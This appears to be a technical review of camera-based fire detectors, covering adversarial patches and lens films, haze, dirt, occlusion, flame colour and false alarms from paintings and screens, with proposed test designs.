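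The physical and digital results differed most under coloured light. The detector's mAP was 0.40 when a coloured lamp lit the room and 0.14 in the team's best digital imitation of that light. A purely digital test would therefore have made the patch look much more effective than it was. The team tested only one room, so the gap may not be the same size elsewhere.

If fire detectors behave similarly, an arsonist would need a large patch close to the flames and facing the camera. Flames often overexpose the image around them, which might stop the patch from working, and a paper patch that close could burn.

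Other physical attacks have worked much better. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), researchers attached specially shaped aluminium stickers to two real cars and filmed them with infrared cameras from various angles and distances. The stickers hid the cars from an object detector 91.49% of the time, compared with 6.21% for random stickers and 0.66% for no stickers. This is strong evidence that designed patterns can still fool a detector when filmed by a real camera. However, the researchers could put the stickers on the target itself, which isn't possible with a flame.

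A sticker on the lens removes that difficulty. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues designed a transparent film with eight blurred, coloured spots to make a detector miss stop signs while still finding cars and people. They stuck the film on a webcam and pointed the camera at a screen showing videos of roads.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
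| Designed spots | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random spots | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

These shares are relative to what the detector found through a clean lens. The designed film caused twice as many missed stop signs as the random one, so the design still had an effect after printing and filming. It also worked in digital tests on two detectors that the team hadn't used to design it. But filming a screen leaves out glare, rain and vibration, and the team controlled exactly where the film sat.

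Plain coloured film impaired detection far more than the designed film and required no calculation. An attacker who can touch the lens can stop the detector from working with a coloured sweet wrapper. An operator might not notice the designed film, however, because everything else still seems to work. In most scenes the detector found the stop sign, but very late. A fire detector with a similar delay could sound the alarm several minutes late if the flames had to grow first.

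The random spots may be the more useful result for fire detection because they resemble dirt, so a few smudges might hide about a fifth of the targets without any attacker. If such dirt affected one camera in ten, it would hide about 2% of fires. A designed film would have to be in place during about 5% of all fires to hide as many. Nobody has measured either of these frequencies for fire cameras, and coloured spots on film only roughly imitate dust.

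### Haze, compression and dirt

Tests usually imitate haze with a formula from atmospheric physics. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can find people in aerial images of disasters, applies it in the form

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*).

*J* is the colour of a point in clear air, *t* the share of its light that reaches the camera, *A* the colour of the haze and *I* the colour recorded. Haze multiplies the difference between a plume and the hillside behind it by *t*, which falls rapidly with distance. If visibility, the distance at which 2% of contrast remains, is 10 kilometres, a plume 5 kilometres away keeps only 14% of its contrast, so one that is 20 levels brighter than the hillside would appear about 3 levels brighter. The same haze would make almost no difference to a camera 20 metres from a fire, so its effect in a car park is a poor guide to its effect on a mountain.

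Simulated fog often does little harm. The models in *COD10K-C* kept about 97% of their usual score for outlining camouflaged objects in fog, whereas motion blur lowered one model's score by 25%. *Fire and smoke real-time detection algorithm for coal mines* reports a similarly small effect for actual flames and smoke, with an mAP of 88.1% in haze, 88.4% in sunshine and 90.3% at night. But the researchers chose only ten images for each condition, with different fires each time. A test that small can't rule out a large loss, and it would be surprising if darkness really made detection easier.

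Dense smoke is a much harder condition. In *Fire360*, Tiwari, Masoud and colleagues (2025) filmed firefighters' training exercises and tested how well a general-purpose object detector could locate equipment such as helmets and hoses. The overlap between its boxes and the correct ones fell from 68.2% in clear scenes to 22.9% in low visibility. On separate questions about the scenes, people stayed above 80% accuracy in all conditions, while a general-purpose AI model fell below 10% in the worst ones. The camera's wide-angle distortion also lowered the scores, and the targets weren't fires. Still, a detector that works in simulated fog may fail in a smoke-filled corridor.

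Developers sometimes add artificial haze to training images. *An Enhanced YOLOv8n-Based Method for Fire Detection in Complex Scenarios* adds fog and motion blur, and describes how fog washes out colours and erases the boundary between flame and smoke. Because fog looks like smoke, training a smoke detector to work in fog could make it more likely to report fog as smoke. Detectors trained this way therefore need to be tested on foggy scenes without fire.

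Published measurements of how compression affects flame or smoke detectors are hard to find. In *First Gradually, Then Suddenly*, Gandor and Nalepa (2022) tested nine detectors of everyday objects on JPEG images and found that performance fell slowly, then steeply, as compression increased. If fire detectors follow the same pattern, an operator who lowers image quality to save bandwidth may notice nothing until the detector suddenly becomes unreliable. Faint smoke could be missed at milder compression than most objects, because compression removes fine, low-contrast detail first.

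The effect of lens dirt on fire detection is also largely unmeasured. The product standards require or offer fault tests for dirty lenses, but those tests don't measure how many fires a detector misses before it signals a fault. Software that detects blocked lenses isn't always reliable. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) reports a test of one such monitor on videos enlarged to 1,280 by 720 pixels, without adjusting its settings. The monitor detected 6 of 18 simulated problems and gave no false alarms in 12 normal sequences. With only 18 problems tested, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 59%.

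Blur from ordinary optics can also make a fire detector fail. Refaeli and colleagues found that realistic blur pushed some fires' scores below an airborne detector's alert threshold. The engineers had tested the network on randomly chosen cases and set a minimum fire intensity that it classified correctly. A verifier then found failures at or above that intensity, which random testing had missed. The result doesn't show how often such failures would occur in flight, because a single bad combination of position, blur and intensity counts as a failure.

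### Partly hidden fires

A proper test of occlusion would cover a growing share of the same fire and record when the detector stopped responding. Published results on partly hidden fires are mostly single examples. *EFA-YOLO* (2024) shows a scene in which the paper's own detector found a partly hidden flame that two standard detectors, YOLOv8m and YOLOv9m, missed. A scene picked to illustrate a new model's strengths is weak evidence of how often either kind of detector fails.

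*Obscured Wildfire Flame Detection By Temporal Analysis of Smoke Patterns* (2023) describes drone footage of a fire starting under a tree. The model failed to detect the hidden flames at first but located them in later frames as the fire grew and the smoke spread. Waiting can therefore overcome some occlusion, but it delays the alarm. It wouldn't help if a pillar hid both the fire and its smoke.

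Sandireddy's results suggest that detectors might be roughly ten to twenty times as likely to miss a fire when its flames are out of sight and only smoke is visible. With thresholds set to miss 5% of all fire and smoke images, the two detectors missed 0.4% and 0.8% of the images that showed both flames and smoke, and 8.2% and 8.6% of those that showed only smoke. But the two groups of images showed different fires, and those with no visible flames were probably often smaller or farther away, which would exaggerate the effect.

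The visible area of a smoke plume may affect detection more than its contrast with the background. *SmokeBench* (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on wildfire images and found that all failed on small plumes, while stronger contrast helped only slightly. If dedicated detectors behave the same way, a tree hiding half a plume would hinder detection more than thin haze over all of it.

WARP also tests occlusion by accident, since the cloud must sometimes have landed on the smoke. Ide and Yang estimate that it could cover a plume completely at only one or two of the 625 positions. Yet YOLOv8n lost only nine detections in total, so most plumes were probably larger than the cloud, or the model drew its box on something else. A larger patch placed only over the smoke would have been a much more informative test.

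### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The two sides could test their claims on the same fires. Researchers would mount several identical cameras side by side, facing a series of small test fires. One camera would have a clean lens, one would have a measured amount of dust on its lens, one would have a film with random spots, and one would have a film designed to hide fire from the detector. Another would look past a board that hides a set share of the flames. A printed patch beside the fire would need separate runs, because every camera would see it. The researchers would rotate the cameras between positions so that none benefited from a slightly better view.

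They would also make digital versions of each condition from the clean camera's recordings, and run a pixel attack on the same frames before and after compression. For a fair comparison, they could adjust each digital version until it matched the physical one on a measured property such as contrast. *AegisBench* sets the severity of most of its damage this way, although its developers found no suitable measure for rain. If the digital versions caused the same misses as the physical ones, later studies could rely on the cheaper digital tests. Schack and colleagues' results with coloured light suggest that some digital versions would not cause the same misses.

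Each detector would keep the threshold chosen beforehand on clean images. The main results would be the share of fires missed, the time to alarm, and the number of false alarms in the same scenes without fire. Because each camera films the same fires, a fairly small experiment could be enough. About 50 fires would usually reveal a gap as large as the one between designed and random lens films, if the camera with random spots missed few fires that the camera with the designed film detected. Detecting a rise in misses from 5% to 10% would take roughly 220 fires, many more than the 21 outdoor fires in BRE's flame tests.

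The case for testing against attackers would be much stronger if the designed film or patch hid many more fires than random patterns of the same size and opacity. If dust and partial occlusion hid as many fires as the designed film or patch, testers should start with dust and occlusion, because both can occur without an attacker. Inspecting a random sample of installed cameras for dirt, blocked views and tampering would then show how often each problem occurs.

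## Whether detectors miss flames that are not orange

Even with a clean lens and clear view, a detector may miss a fire if its flames are an unusual colour. Older detectors that relied on fixed colour rules can miss such fires because the rules exclude those colours. It is uncertain whether trained networks also miss them, because no published study appears to have measured their miss rate by flame colour. The evidence comes from networks trained without colour, fire tests with pale alcohol flames, and experiments that changed colour along with other things.

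### Where flame colours come from

The yellow and orange of a wood fire come from soot, tiny particles of carbon that form when fuel burns with too little air. Hot soot glows much as a heated iron bar does. The wavelength at which such a glow is strongest depends on its temperature:

λ = 2,898 / *T*,

with λ in micrometres and *T* in kelvin. At 1,700 K, or about 1,400°C, the peak is at 1.7 micrometres, well into the infrared. Only the edge of the glow is visible, and most of that is red and orange. An ideal glowing body at this temperature emits about 26 times as much light at 600 nanometres (orange) as at 450 nanometres (blue). This is why red is usually the highest of the three colour values in a picture of a flame, and blue the lowest.

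Soot's glow would peak in the blue only at about 6,400 K, far hotter than any building fire. Wang's doctoral thesis, *The development and utilization of low-cost near infrared imagers for fire detection* (2021), instead traces the blue of burning gas to short-lived fragments of fuel molecules, including CH, which emits light at 430 nanometres, and C₂, which emits at about 515. Yellow flames contain these fragments too, mostly near the base, but the soot outshines them. Blue dominates when fuel and air mix before they burn.

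Metals add their own colours to flames because heat gives their atoms or compounds extra energy, which they release as light at a few fixed wavelengths.

| Flame colour | Source of the light | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow or orange | Glowing soot | Wood, plastics, fabric, petrol |
| Blue | Fragments of fuel molecules | Gas burners, some gas leaks, alcohol |
| Green | Copper or barium compounds | Burning cables, fireworks, chemical stores |
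| Red | Strontium or lithium compounds | Flares, fireworks, some battery fires |
| Violet | Potassium compounds | Chemical stores, some fireworks |
| Almost none | Hydrogen or methanol burning with little or no soot | Hydrogen plants, rocket test stands, methanol fuel stores |

Flames of other colours often appear alongside orange ones. A cable fire may have green edges where the copper is hot, while the burning plastic around it produces plenty of soot, which glows orange. A gas leak that sets fire to furniture soon has yellow flames as well. A detector that recognises only orange would probably still raise the alarm in these fires, but late. The danger is greater when the fuel itself produces little soot.

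Hydrogen is the extreme case because it contains no carbon and so can't form soot. Harper, Norman and Exley describe hydrogen fires as effectively invisible in daylight, and as a serious hazard in the aerospace industry, which uses hydrogen as rocket fuel. In a dark room the flame can look faintly blue or red. Researchers still disagree about whether the red comes from water vapour, sodium in airborne dust or hydrogen atoms.

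### What the camera adds

The colour in a stored image can differ from the colour of the flame. Suppose a camera records an orange flame as (250, 150, 40), its red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 255. If stored values rose in proportion to the light, a flame of the same colour but four times as bright would need values of (1000, 600, 160). The camera can't store anything above 255, so it would record (255, 255, 160), a pale yellow. At eight times the original brightness, it would record pure white.

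Overexposure has the same effect on other colours. A blue flame recorded as (70, 120, 240) would also turn white at four times the brightness, leaving no trace of its original colour in the image. Blue flames are usually too dim for this, and white cores are mainly a problem with large, sooty fires or with cameras set for a dark room.

White balance can remove a flame's orange colour even without overexposure. If a fire is the main source of light, the camera may correct for its orange glow as it would for ordinary lighting. Suppose firelight makes a grey wall appear as RGB (200, 110, 60). To turn the wall grey again, the camera multiplies red by 0.55 and blue by about 1.83. The same correction changes the orange flame from (250, 150, 40) to about (138, 150, 73), a dull yellow-green. Wang notes that automatic white balance has shifted colours significantly in many fire detection studies,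 and recommends a camera with fixed settings.

Infrared light shifts a flame's recorded colour in a different way. Camera sensors can detect light just beyond the red end of the visible range, so most colour cameras have a filter that blocks it. Wang filmed a methane flame with and without this filter and measured its hue, the position of a colour on a circle where red is at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. With the filter, the yellow-to-red part of the flame had hues between 0° and 60° or between 320° and 360°. Without it, the flame looked purplish, with hues of about 280° to 310°. A camera with a poor infrared filter could produce a weaker purple tint.

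Many security cameras move their infrared-blocking filter aside at night to gain light, and record only brightness. In these images, orange and blue flames differ only in brightness, shape and texture. NexFire Pro's detector missed more than a third of the fire and smoke in such images before contrast correction. The images were also dark and low in contrast, so the missing colour may explain only part of the misses.

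### Fixed colour rules

Before neural networks became common, many detectors examined each pixel and applied a rule that engineers had written by hand. One widely used rule, which dates from 2004, has three conditions:

- *R* ≥ *R*ₜ
- *R* ≥ *G* > *B*
- *S* ≥ (255 − *R*) × *S*ₜ / *R*ₜ

*R*, *G* and *B* are the pixel's red, green and blue values. *S* is its saturation, or strength of colour, calculated here as 100 × (highest value − lowest value) / highest value. The recommended thresholds are 115 to 135 for *R*ₜ and 55 to 65 for *S*ₜ. The first condition rejects pixels with too little red, the second requires the three values to be in the order that glowing soot produces, and the third requires stronger colour in darker pixels.

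With *R*ₜ at 125 and *S*ₜ at 60, the orange pixel (250, 150, 40) passes easily. Its saturation is 84, and the third condition requires only 2.4. The rule gives these results for other pixels:

| What the camera records | Red, green, blue | Conditions failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange flame | 250, 150, 40 | None | Accepted as fire |
| Painted orange flame | 250, 150, 40 | None | Accepted as fire |
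| Blue gas flame | 70, 120, 240 | All three | Rejected |
| Green flame | 90, 230, 120 | All three | Rejected |
| Overexposed flame | 255, 255, 255 | Second | Rejected |
| Orange flame after white balance | 138, 150, 73 | Second and third | Rejected |
| Orange flame with 120 added to blue by infrared | 250, 150, 160 | Second | Rejected |

The same rule therefore causes both misses and false alarms. Changing the thresholds can't solve this, because the painted flame and the real one have identical values. An engineer could add a second rule for blue flames, but that rule would also match much of the sky.

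Small differences in a colour rule can also change the result. The pale yellow pixel from the overexposed flame, (255, 255, 160), satisfies *R* ≥ *G* > *B* but fails the stricter *R* > *G* > *B*, which also appears in the literature. A real flame contains many pixels, so a detector may still find the orange rim around a white core, but it will underestimate the size of the fire and may reject it as too small.

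The high detection rates reported for early colour rules may not apply to flames that are not orange. *Fire detection in video sequences using a generic color model* (Celik and Demirel, 2009) uses a colour format that separates brightness from colour and reports detection rates of up to 99%. *Fire pixel classification using fuzzy logic and statistical color model* (2007) also reports a rate of up to 99%, with false alarms on 9.5% of images that contained fire-coloured regions but no fire. Neither summary breaks down the fires by colour. If nearly all the test flames were orange, a rule that rejected every blue flame could still score 99%. Sandireddy adds that such rules are sensitive to shadows and changes in brightness.

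*Towards a Solid Solution of Real-time Fire and Flame Detection* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) compares two fire detectors and includes a test on a white flame. The 64 videos used were divided into 200-frame sections, and 442 of these sections showed fire. An older method by Töreyin and Cetin, which includes a colour threshold, found 70% of the fire sections. Jiang and colleagues' method, which learned colour and texture from examples, found 82% with almost the same precision. In a video of a white flame in a back yard, the older method missed five sections and the learned one missed none. Jiang and colleagues attribute the older method's low recall mainly to its colour threshold, which rejected bright flames. The older method also raised false alarms on skin and yellow shirts.

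The comparison probably makes the learned method look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues cut its training examples from videos in the same collection, so that white flame may have been in its training data. They also picked the individual videos to illustrate typical results. Still, the older method failed on bright flames, as the pixel example would lead one to expect.

In *Automating Fire Watch in Industrial Environments through Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring* (2019), Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell of Idaho National Laboratory tested colour rules for use in nuclear power plants, where workers sometimes have to stand watch for fires. They combined the 2004 rule with Celik and Demirel's and classed a frame as fire if at least 1% of its pixels satisfied every condition. On 62 videos, half of which showed fire, this method found only 60% of the fire frames and raised false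 alarms on 3% of the frames without fire.

They then used the colour rules only to select parts of the picture for a neural network to examine. The network received ten frames, one second apart, so it could learn how those parts changed over time. The combined system detected the fire in every fire video and gave false alarms on 8% of the videos without fire.

| | Colour rules alone | Colour rules and network |
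|---|---|---|
| Fire videos missed | 39% | 0% |
| Harmless videos reported as fire | 0% | 8% |

Flames that failed the colour rules never reached the network, so it could not have solved the colour problem. The improvement more likely came from detecting smaller fires. The combined system needed only 300 fire-coloured pixels in a region, about 0.014% of a high-definition frame, while the first method needed 1%. Many of the fires that the first method missed were probably small orange ones.

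The result of no misses is also uncertain, because with only 31 fire videos the true miss rate could be as high as 9%. And 8% of 31 harmless videos would be two and a half videos, so some may have been left out of the count. The report doesn't explain this discrepancy. The network could examine only videos in which the colour rules had selected regions in ten successive frames. If Al Rashdan and colleagues excluded the other videos, a fire with blue flames would be missing from the results instead of counting as a miss.

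Some detectors still use colour rules to filter a neural network's output. In Dumitru and Spînu's system, this colour check rejected many images of real fire and smoke. A detector advertised as using a trained network may therefore still be unable to report a blue flame, so buyers should ask whether it also checks colour, either before or after the network.

### Colour in trained networks

A neural network has no colour thresholds written by hand, but it can learn something similar if it uses orange as a shortcut.

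The 2025 *Sensors* study that attacked a fire classifier with FGSM also compared how well the classifier learned from the same images in three formats. It labelled 95% of the test images correctly in ordinary RGB (red, green and blue values), 92% in HSV (hue, saturation and brightness) and 91% in greyscale (brightness only). The researchers conclude that colour is essential for robust fire detection.

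Their own results make colour look less important. Accuracy fell from 95% with RGB to 92% with HSV, but lost colour can't explain the drop because HSV contains the same information as RGB, apart from rounding. The difference may come from chance or from a network design that suits RGB better. Greyscale, which removes colour, scored only one point below HSV. On 300 test images, that is about 285 correct labels for RGB, 276 for HSV and 273 for greyscale, a difference of only about three images between HSV and greyscale.

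The sample is too small to rank the formats with confidence. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for RGB and 3.2 for greyscale. All the models labelled the same images, so a better comparison would count the images that one model got right and another got wrong, but the study doesn't report those counts. The 12-image gap between RGB and greyscale would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance if the two models never made the same mistake, but would be convincing for these images if they shared most of their mistakes. Each format also seems to have had only one training run, and a second run could change the order.

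Even a perfect greyscale result would not show that a colour-trained network can recognise a blue flame. The greyscale model trained without colour and had to learn other features. A model trained on colour images could rely on orange instead. A simple example shows the difference. Let *c* be 1 if a region is orange and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 if it has the shape of a flame. Suppose the two models learn these raw scores, which they convert to probabilities in the usual way:

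- Colour model: *z* = −3 + 4*c* + 2*s*
- Greyscale model: *z* = −3 + 6*s*

The colour and greyscale models both give an orange flame a score of 3, or a 95% probability of fire. For a blue flame, the greyscale model's score remains 3, but the colour model's falls to −1, or 27%. At a threshold of 0.5, the colour model misses the fire, even though the models did equally well on every orange flame. The greyscale experiment shows that features other than colour were available, but not that the colour model used them.

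The study's LIME maps are only weak evidence that the model relied on colour. The maps for the RGB model mostly highlighted intense red and orange areas. But the flames in those images were red and orange, so maps for a model that recognised flames by shape would have highlighted much the same areas.

Jiang and colleagues also tested an older type of classifier with and without colour on small cropped pictures. It scored 85% using only patterns of brightness, 86% with RGB colour added and 92% with colour in the Lab format, which separates lightness from colour. RGB was the weakest colour format on its own in this test, but the strongest in the *Sensors* study. The benefit of colour evidently depends on how it is encoded, which is another reason not to treat the 95% result as a general finding about fire.

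In another laboratory experiment, researchers burned ethanol, propanol and pentane in a dish 106 millimetres wide and trained three networks to identify the fuel from a photograph of the flame. All three were more than 99% accurate on test photographs of the same dish. On flames from a 75-millimetre dish, accuracy fell to between 37% and 80%, depending on the network and how closely the researchers had cropped the picture. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

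The high scores are probably due largely to near-duplicate pictures, because the camera took about three photographs a second of the same burning dish. The drop with a smaller dish suggests that the networks had learned the size of each flame as well as its appearance. The researchers calculated that accuracy would rise from 80% to 96% if at least six of ten photographs had to agree, but this assumes that errors are independent, which is seldom true of photographs taken within a few seconds. More importantly, every picture showed a fire, and a network that mistakes ethanol for propanol names the wrong fuel without missing a fire. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often networks miss pale flames.

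The *Sensors* study proposes varying colours at random during training. This should make a network rely less on orange, and it requires no new pictures. However, orange is also real evidence of fire, so a network that learned to ignore colour entirely might mistake more fountains, flags and clouds for flames. After such training, a developer would need to measure false alarms as well as misses.

### Pale and invisible flames

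BRE's outdoor tests came closest to testing flame colour directly. Two video detectors responded similarly to yellow heptane flames and pale methylated-spirit flames. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only six methylated-spirit fires and fifteen heptane fires, and Chagger gives figures for only one detector.

The fires also differed in size. The test method specifies a tray 330 millimetres square for heptane and one 500 millimetres square, with 2.3 times the area, for methylated spirits. Equal response times could therefore hide a weaker response to alcohol flames. Alcohol burning in a tray that wide usually produces some yellow as well as blue, so the result doesn't show how a detector would respond to a clean blue gas flame. BRE also doesn't say whether either detector used a trained network. The pale fires in the product standards are alcohol fires too, and leave the same gaps.

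Published tests of trained colour-camera detectors on hydrogen flames are hard to find. In daylight, better training would probably help little, because a network can't recognise a flame that leaves almost no trace in the image. It might learn to detect shimmering air or scorched surroundings, but these also appear in many harmless scenes.

The practical way to detect flames that are not orange is to record other wavelengths. In a section of *Roadmap on UV-C photodetectors* (2026), Maestre, Nogales and colleagues explain that hydrogen and methanol flames emit ultraviolet light between 200 and 260 nanometres. Some detectors combine an infrared sensor with a sensitive ultraviolet tube that rejects the infrared sensor's false alarms. These tubes are fragile, wear out and need a high voltage, so researchers are trying to replace them with solid-state sensors. Wang notes that smoke and water in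 the air also weaken detection by absorbing much of the ultraviolet.

Infrared detectors can also miss flames from certain fuels. A common type detects hot carbon dioxide at about 4.3 micrometres. Burning hydrogen produces water vapour but no carbon dioxide, so a detector tuned only to that wavelength would be a poor choice for a hydrogen plant.

A camera described in NASA's *Energy and Environment* detects the flame by its water vapour instead. It has two near-infrared sensors, one for a band in which hot water vapour glows strongly and one for a band in which the flame emits little. The camera subtracts the second image from the first to remove most of the background, then overlays the remaining flame on an ordinary colour picture. It can detect a hydrogen flame 8 centimetres high from about 46 metres. Wang filmed methane and hydrogen flames in the near infrared with a much cheaper sensor,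 and built a two-camera fire detection system from such parts for less than £100. The tests of that system used ordinary fires, so they don't establish how reliably it would detect hydrogen.

### A test that changes only the colour

A tester can isolate the effect of flame colour by taking pictures of ordinary fires that a detector already classifies well, changing only the hue of the flames, and recording how many fires the detector still reports. Comparing real fires of different colours can't isolate this effect, because those fires also differ in brightness, size and texture.

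The editing software needs a mask that marks every flame pixel, because changing a whole box would also recolour the wall behind the fire. In *Detection of Fire in Images and Video*, Poledník (2015) inserted computer-generated fires into films of real places. This is a convenient source of masks because the program produces an exact one, along with separate layers for the flames, their shadows and the light they cast. A network trained only on squares cut from fire images made this way detected the fire in all 50 real photographs used to test it. That suggests the artificial flames are realistic enough to be useful, although a tester should also include photographs of real fires with hand-drawn masks.

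Brightness has to stay the same, and simple hue controls don't ensure this. A standard formula for the brightness of a pixel is

*Y* = 0.299*R* + 0.587*G* + 0.114*B*.

The orange pixel (250, 150, 40) has a brightness of 167. Rotating its hue to blue in HSV gives (40, 102, 250), which has a brightness of 100. If a detector missed the recoloured fire, the tester couldn't tell whether the cause was the change in hue or the 40% loss of brightness.

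A better method separates each pixel into its brightness *Y* and two colour values, *u* and *v*, which describe how far blue and red differ from that brightness. The program leaves *Y* alone and rotates the colour values by an angle θ:

*u*′ = *k*(*u* cos θ − *v* sin θ)

*v*′ = *k*(*u* sin θ + *v* cos θ)

The factor *k* weakens the colour because a screen can't show a blue that is both very strong and as bright as orange. With *k* at 0.5, the original pixel becomes (209, 159, 104), a pale orange, and a rotation of 180° turns it into (126, 176, 231), a pale blue. Both have a brightness of 167, so it is fairer to compare the pale blue with the pale orange than with the original strong orange.

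The tester would repeat this at 30° intervals, giving twelve versions of each fire, and plot recall against hue at the detector's usual threshold. A level line would mean the detector doesn't depend on flames being orange. If recall were 95% at orange and 40% at blue, the detector would clearly rely on colour. With 200 fires, the margin of error at each point would be at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large drop.

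Several controls would make the result easier to interpret. The tester should edit one version in the same way without changing its hue, to check whether the mask's edges or re-saving the file affects the score. White pixels have no hue to rotate, so a detector could appear to tolerate blue flames when the editing had barely changed them. The tester should therefore report results separately for flames that are mostly overexposed. If firelight on nearby walls stays orange, the detector may respond to that glow instead of the flame, so the tester should run the experiment both with the original glow and with the glow recoloured to match the flame. Applying the same rotation to sunsets, lamps and orange jackets would show whether false alarms also depend on colour.

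A recoloured wood fire keeps its original texture, whereas real blue flames are usually dimmer, smoother and more transparent. The edited images may therefore make blue flames seem easier to detect than they are, so the tester should confirm the result with real flames in a fire laboratory. A gas burner provides a simple comparison because its flame is yellow with the air slots closed and blue with them open. Small alcohol fires with different metal salts would add green, red and violet flames while keeping the fuel and dish the same. Dimming the brighter flames with a grey filter in front of the camera would help separate the effects of colour and brightness. Repeating the tests with automatic white balance and in night mode would include the camera's own effects.

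## Whether paintings, sketches and screens showing fire set off alarms

A painted flame can have the same pixel values as a real one, so fixed colour rules accept both. A trained network can also use the picture frame, the surrounding wall and how the flame moves. Whether it does depends partly on whether its developers' definition of "fire" included pictures of fire.

### What the label means

A program that sorts a museum's digital pictures by subject should label a watercolour of a burning house "fire", but a fire alarm should ignore it. If a model is shown 100 photographs of real fires and 100 paintings of fires and labels all 200 "fire", it is 100% accurate as a picture sorter but 50% accurate as an alarm, because every painting causes a false alarm.

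Real flames add a further complication, because many of them need no alarm either.

| What the camera sees | Looks like fire | Something is burning | Alarm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour of a forest fire | Yes | No | No |
| Film of a fire on a television | Yes | No | No |
| Electric fireplace | Yes | No | No |
| Candle on a dinner table | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Burning curtain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
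| Burning curtain seen in a mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A training set with a single label can match only one of the last three columns. DetectiumFire, the collection by Liu and colleagues, has more detailed labels than most. Its annotators drew boxes around candle and stove flames as well as house fires, then graded each fire on a four-step scale from "no risk" to "high risk". A developer can therefore train a model to find every flame or only the dangerous ones. But the team doesn't mention paintings or screens when describing its harmless images.

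DetectiumFire also contains about 8,000 AI-generated pictures of fire, all labelled as fire, so a model trained on them learns to classify realistic pictures of fire as fire. An object detector trained only on one set of generated pictures reached an mAP of 33.5% on real photographs, compared with 43.7% for one trained on real photographs. Training on both real and generated pictures raised the mAP to 44.5%.

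Those results suggest that a realistic depiction contains much of what a detector uses to recognise real fire. They don't prove that a detector would raise an alarm at a poster, because the experiment tested only whether detectors trained on generated pictures could recognise fire in real photographs, not the reverse. The quality of the generated pictures evidently matters too, since detectors trained on an older collection, FLAME_SD, scored between 2% and 3.5%.

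Other developers try to remove depictions altogether. Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026), in *SAFIRE*, gathered 83,000 images of fire and smoke, mostly from the internet, and used an AI model to write captions and questions about them. They instructed the model to avoid symbolic images. They also dropped a planned category of welding pictures, partly because their searches often returned icons. This makes sense for a collection about real fires, but for an alarm, some of the discarded icons and drawings would have been useful as examples labelled harmless.

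### A drawing as a file and a picture in a room

People who ask whether a drawing sets off a detector may mean a drawing given to the model as an image file or a drawing in a room that a camera is filming. In the image file, the drawing fills the frame. An installed camera receives such an image only if someone tampers with the video or holds a picture up to the lens. It normally films a room in which a picture takes up a small area, often at an angle and behind reflective glass.

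The difference in size alone can change the result. At 10 metres, a camera with a 60° lens covers about 11.5 metres across. In a frame shrunk to 640 pixels wide, a 60-centimetre-wide painting would be 33 pixels wide, and a flame filling a third of the canvas would be 11 pixels wide. At that size the brush strokes disappear, and the painted flame is little more than an orange patch. At 2 metres the same flame would be 55 pixels wide, and the paint might be recognisable as paint.

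A pencil sketch becomes harder to distinguish from its paper as the camera moves further away. At 10 metres, each pixel covers about 18 millimetres of wall, so a line 1 millimetre thick darkens a pixel by at most 6%. A model that recognises every sketch in a file-based test might therefore never detect one on an office wall.

A camera also can't tell a small flame nearby from a large one far away. Bosch's *AVIOTEC 8000i IR Planning manual* (2024), a guide to a commercial fire-detecting camera, gives the smallest detectable flame as 1.1% of the picture's width. With a 60° lens, that is a flame 30 centimetres wide at 23.6 metres. A flame that wide on a poster would be large enough at the same distance, as would a 5-centimetre flame on a phone at up to about 4 metres. The minimum size therefore rules out few pictures of fire. The camera also analyses how the suspected flame behaves over time,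 so a poster should be less likely to trigger it than a film.

### What has set off detectors so far

No published study appears to have measured how often paintings or sketches set off fire detectors. Counts of false alarms from televisions, posters and electric fireplaces are also hard to find. The clearest direct evidence is the BRE experiment in which all eight cameras of one type raised an alarm at a looped film of a flame played on a laptop.

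According to Chagger, the cameras were set to medium sensitivity and responded at an average distance of 2.3 metres. If the flame's apparent size determined that distance, a screen showing the flame five times as large could trigger them from almost 12 metres.

However, the film was unusually well suited to triggering an alarm, because the flame in the repeated segment grew and shrank smoothly without a cut. A feature film changes shot every few seconds, which might interrupt the pattern the detector needs. The experiment also tested only one product, in 2019 or earlier. It shows that a screen can trigger a commercial flame detector, but not how many of today's detectors would respond.

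The 2017 version of the ISO standard let laboratories test detectors with filmed fires, but it also required detectors to be immune to "phenomena that can cause unwanted alarms". Taken literally, this requirement could cover a television showing a fire, which would conflict with the filmed tests. FIA explains that tests of this immunity were optional.

Detectors' responses to lamps give some indication of how they might respond to electric fireplaces. A warm wall lamp in a bedroom, street lights at night and decorative lights were among the harmless images that Sandireddy's two detectors scored highest. An electric fireplace adds moving, flame-shaped light to the warm colour of a lamp, so it should be at least as hard to reject. Bosch also warns that blinking lights can cause false alarms.

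In video tests, Dumitru and Spînu's system raised an alarm only if a detection persisted. This cut false alarms from 52% to 4% of harmless clips, and the system still detected 23 of 24 fire clips. But waiting wouldn't help with a painting, or with a film of a log fire playing all evening in a hotel, because the image stays in view.

A picture of fire might also make a detector miss a real fire. Bosch tells installers to avoid flame-coloured backgrounds because the camera can't reliably detect a fire in front of them. A large mural of a volcano could therefore make a real fire harder to detect, even if the mural never triggered an alarm.

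### Texture and outline

Whether a watercolour or a line sketch of a fire triggers a detector should depend on which features the network learned to use. A watercolour often keeps the orange and yellow, the gradual change between them and the soft edges, while a line sketch keeps only the outline.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, devised an experiment to separate the two. They altered pictures so that the outline belonged to one object and the surface to another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then counted how often people and networks named the object that matched the outline or the one that matched the surface:

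shape bias = outline answers / (outline answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, which usually labelled the image "elephant". Training the same network on pictures repainted in the styles of many artworks raised its shape bias to 81%. The repainting made texture useless as a clue, so the network had to learn outlines.

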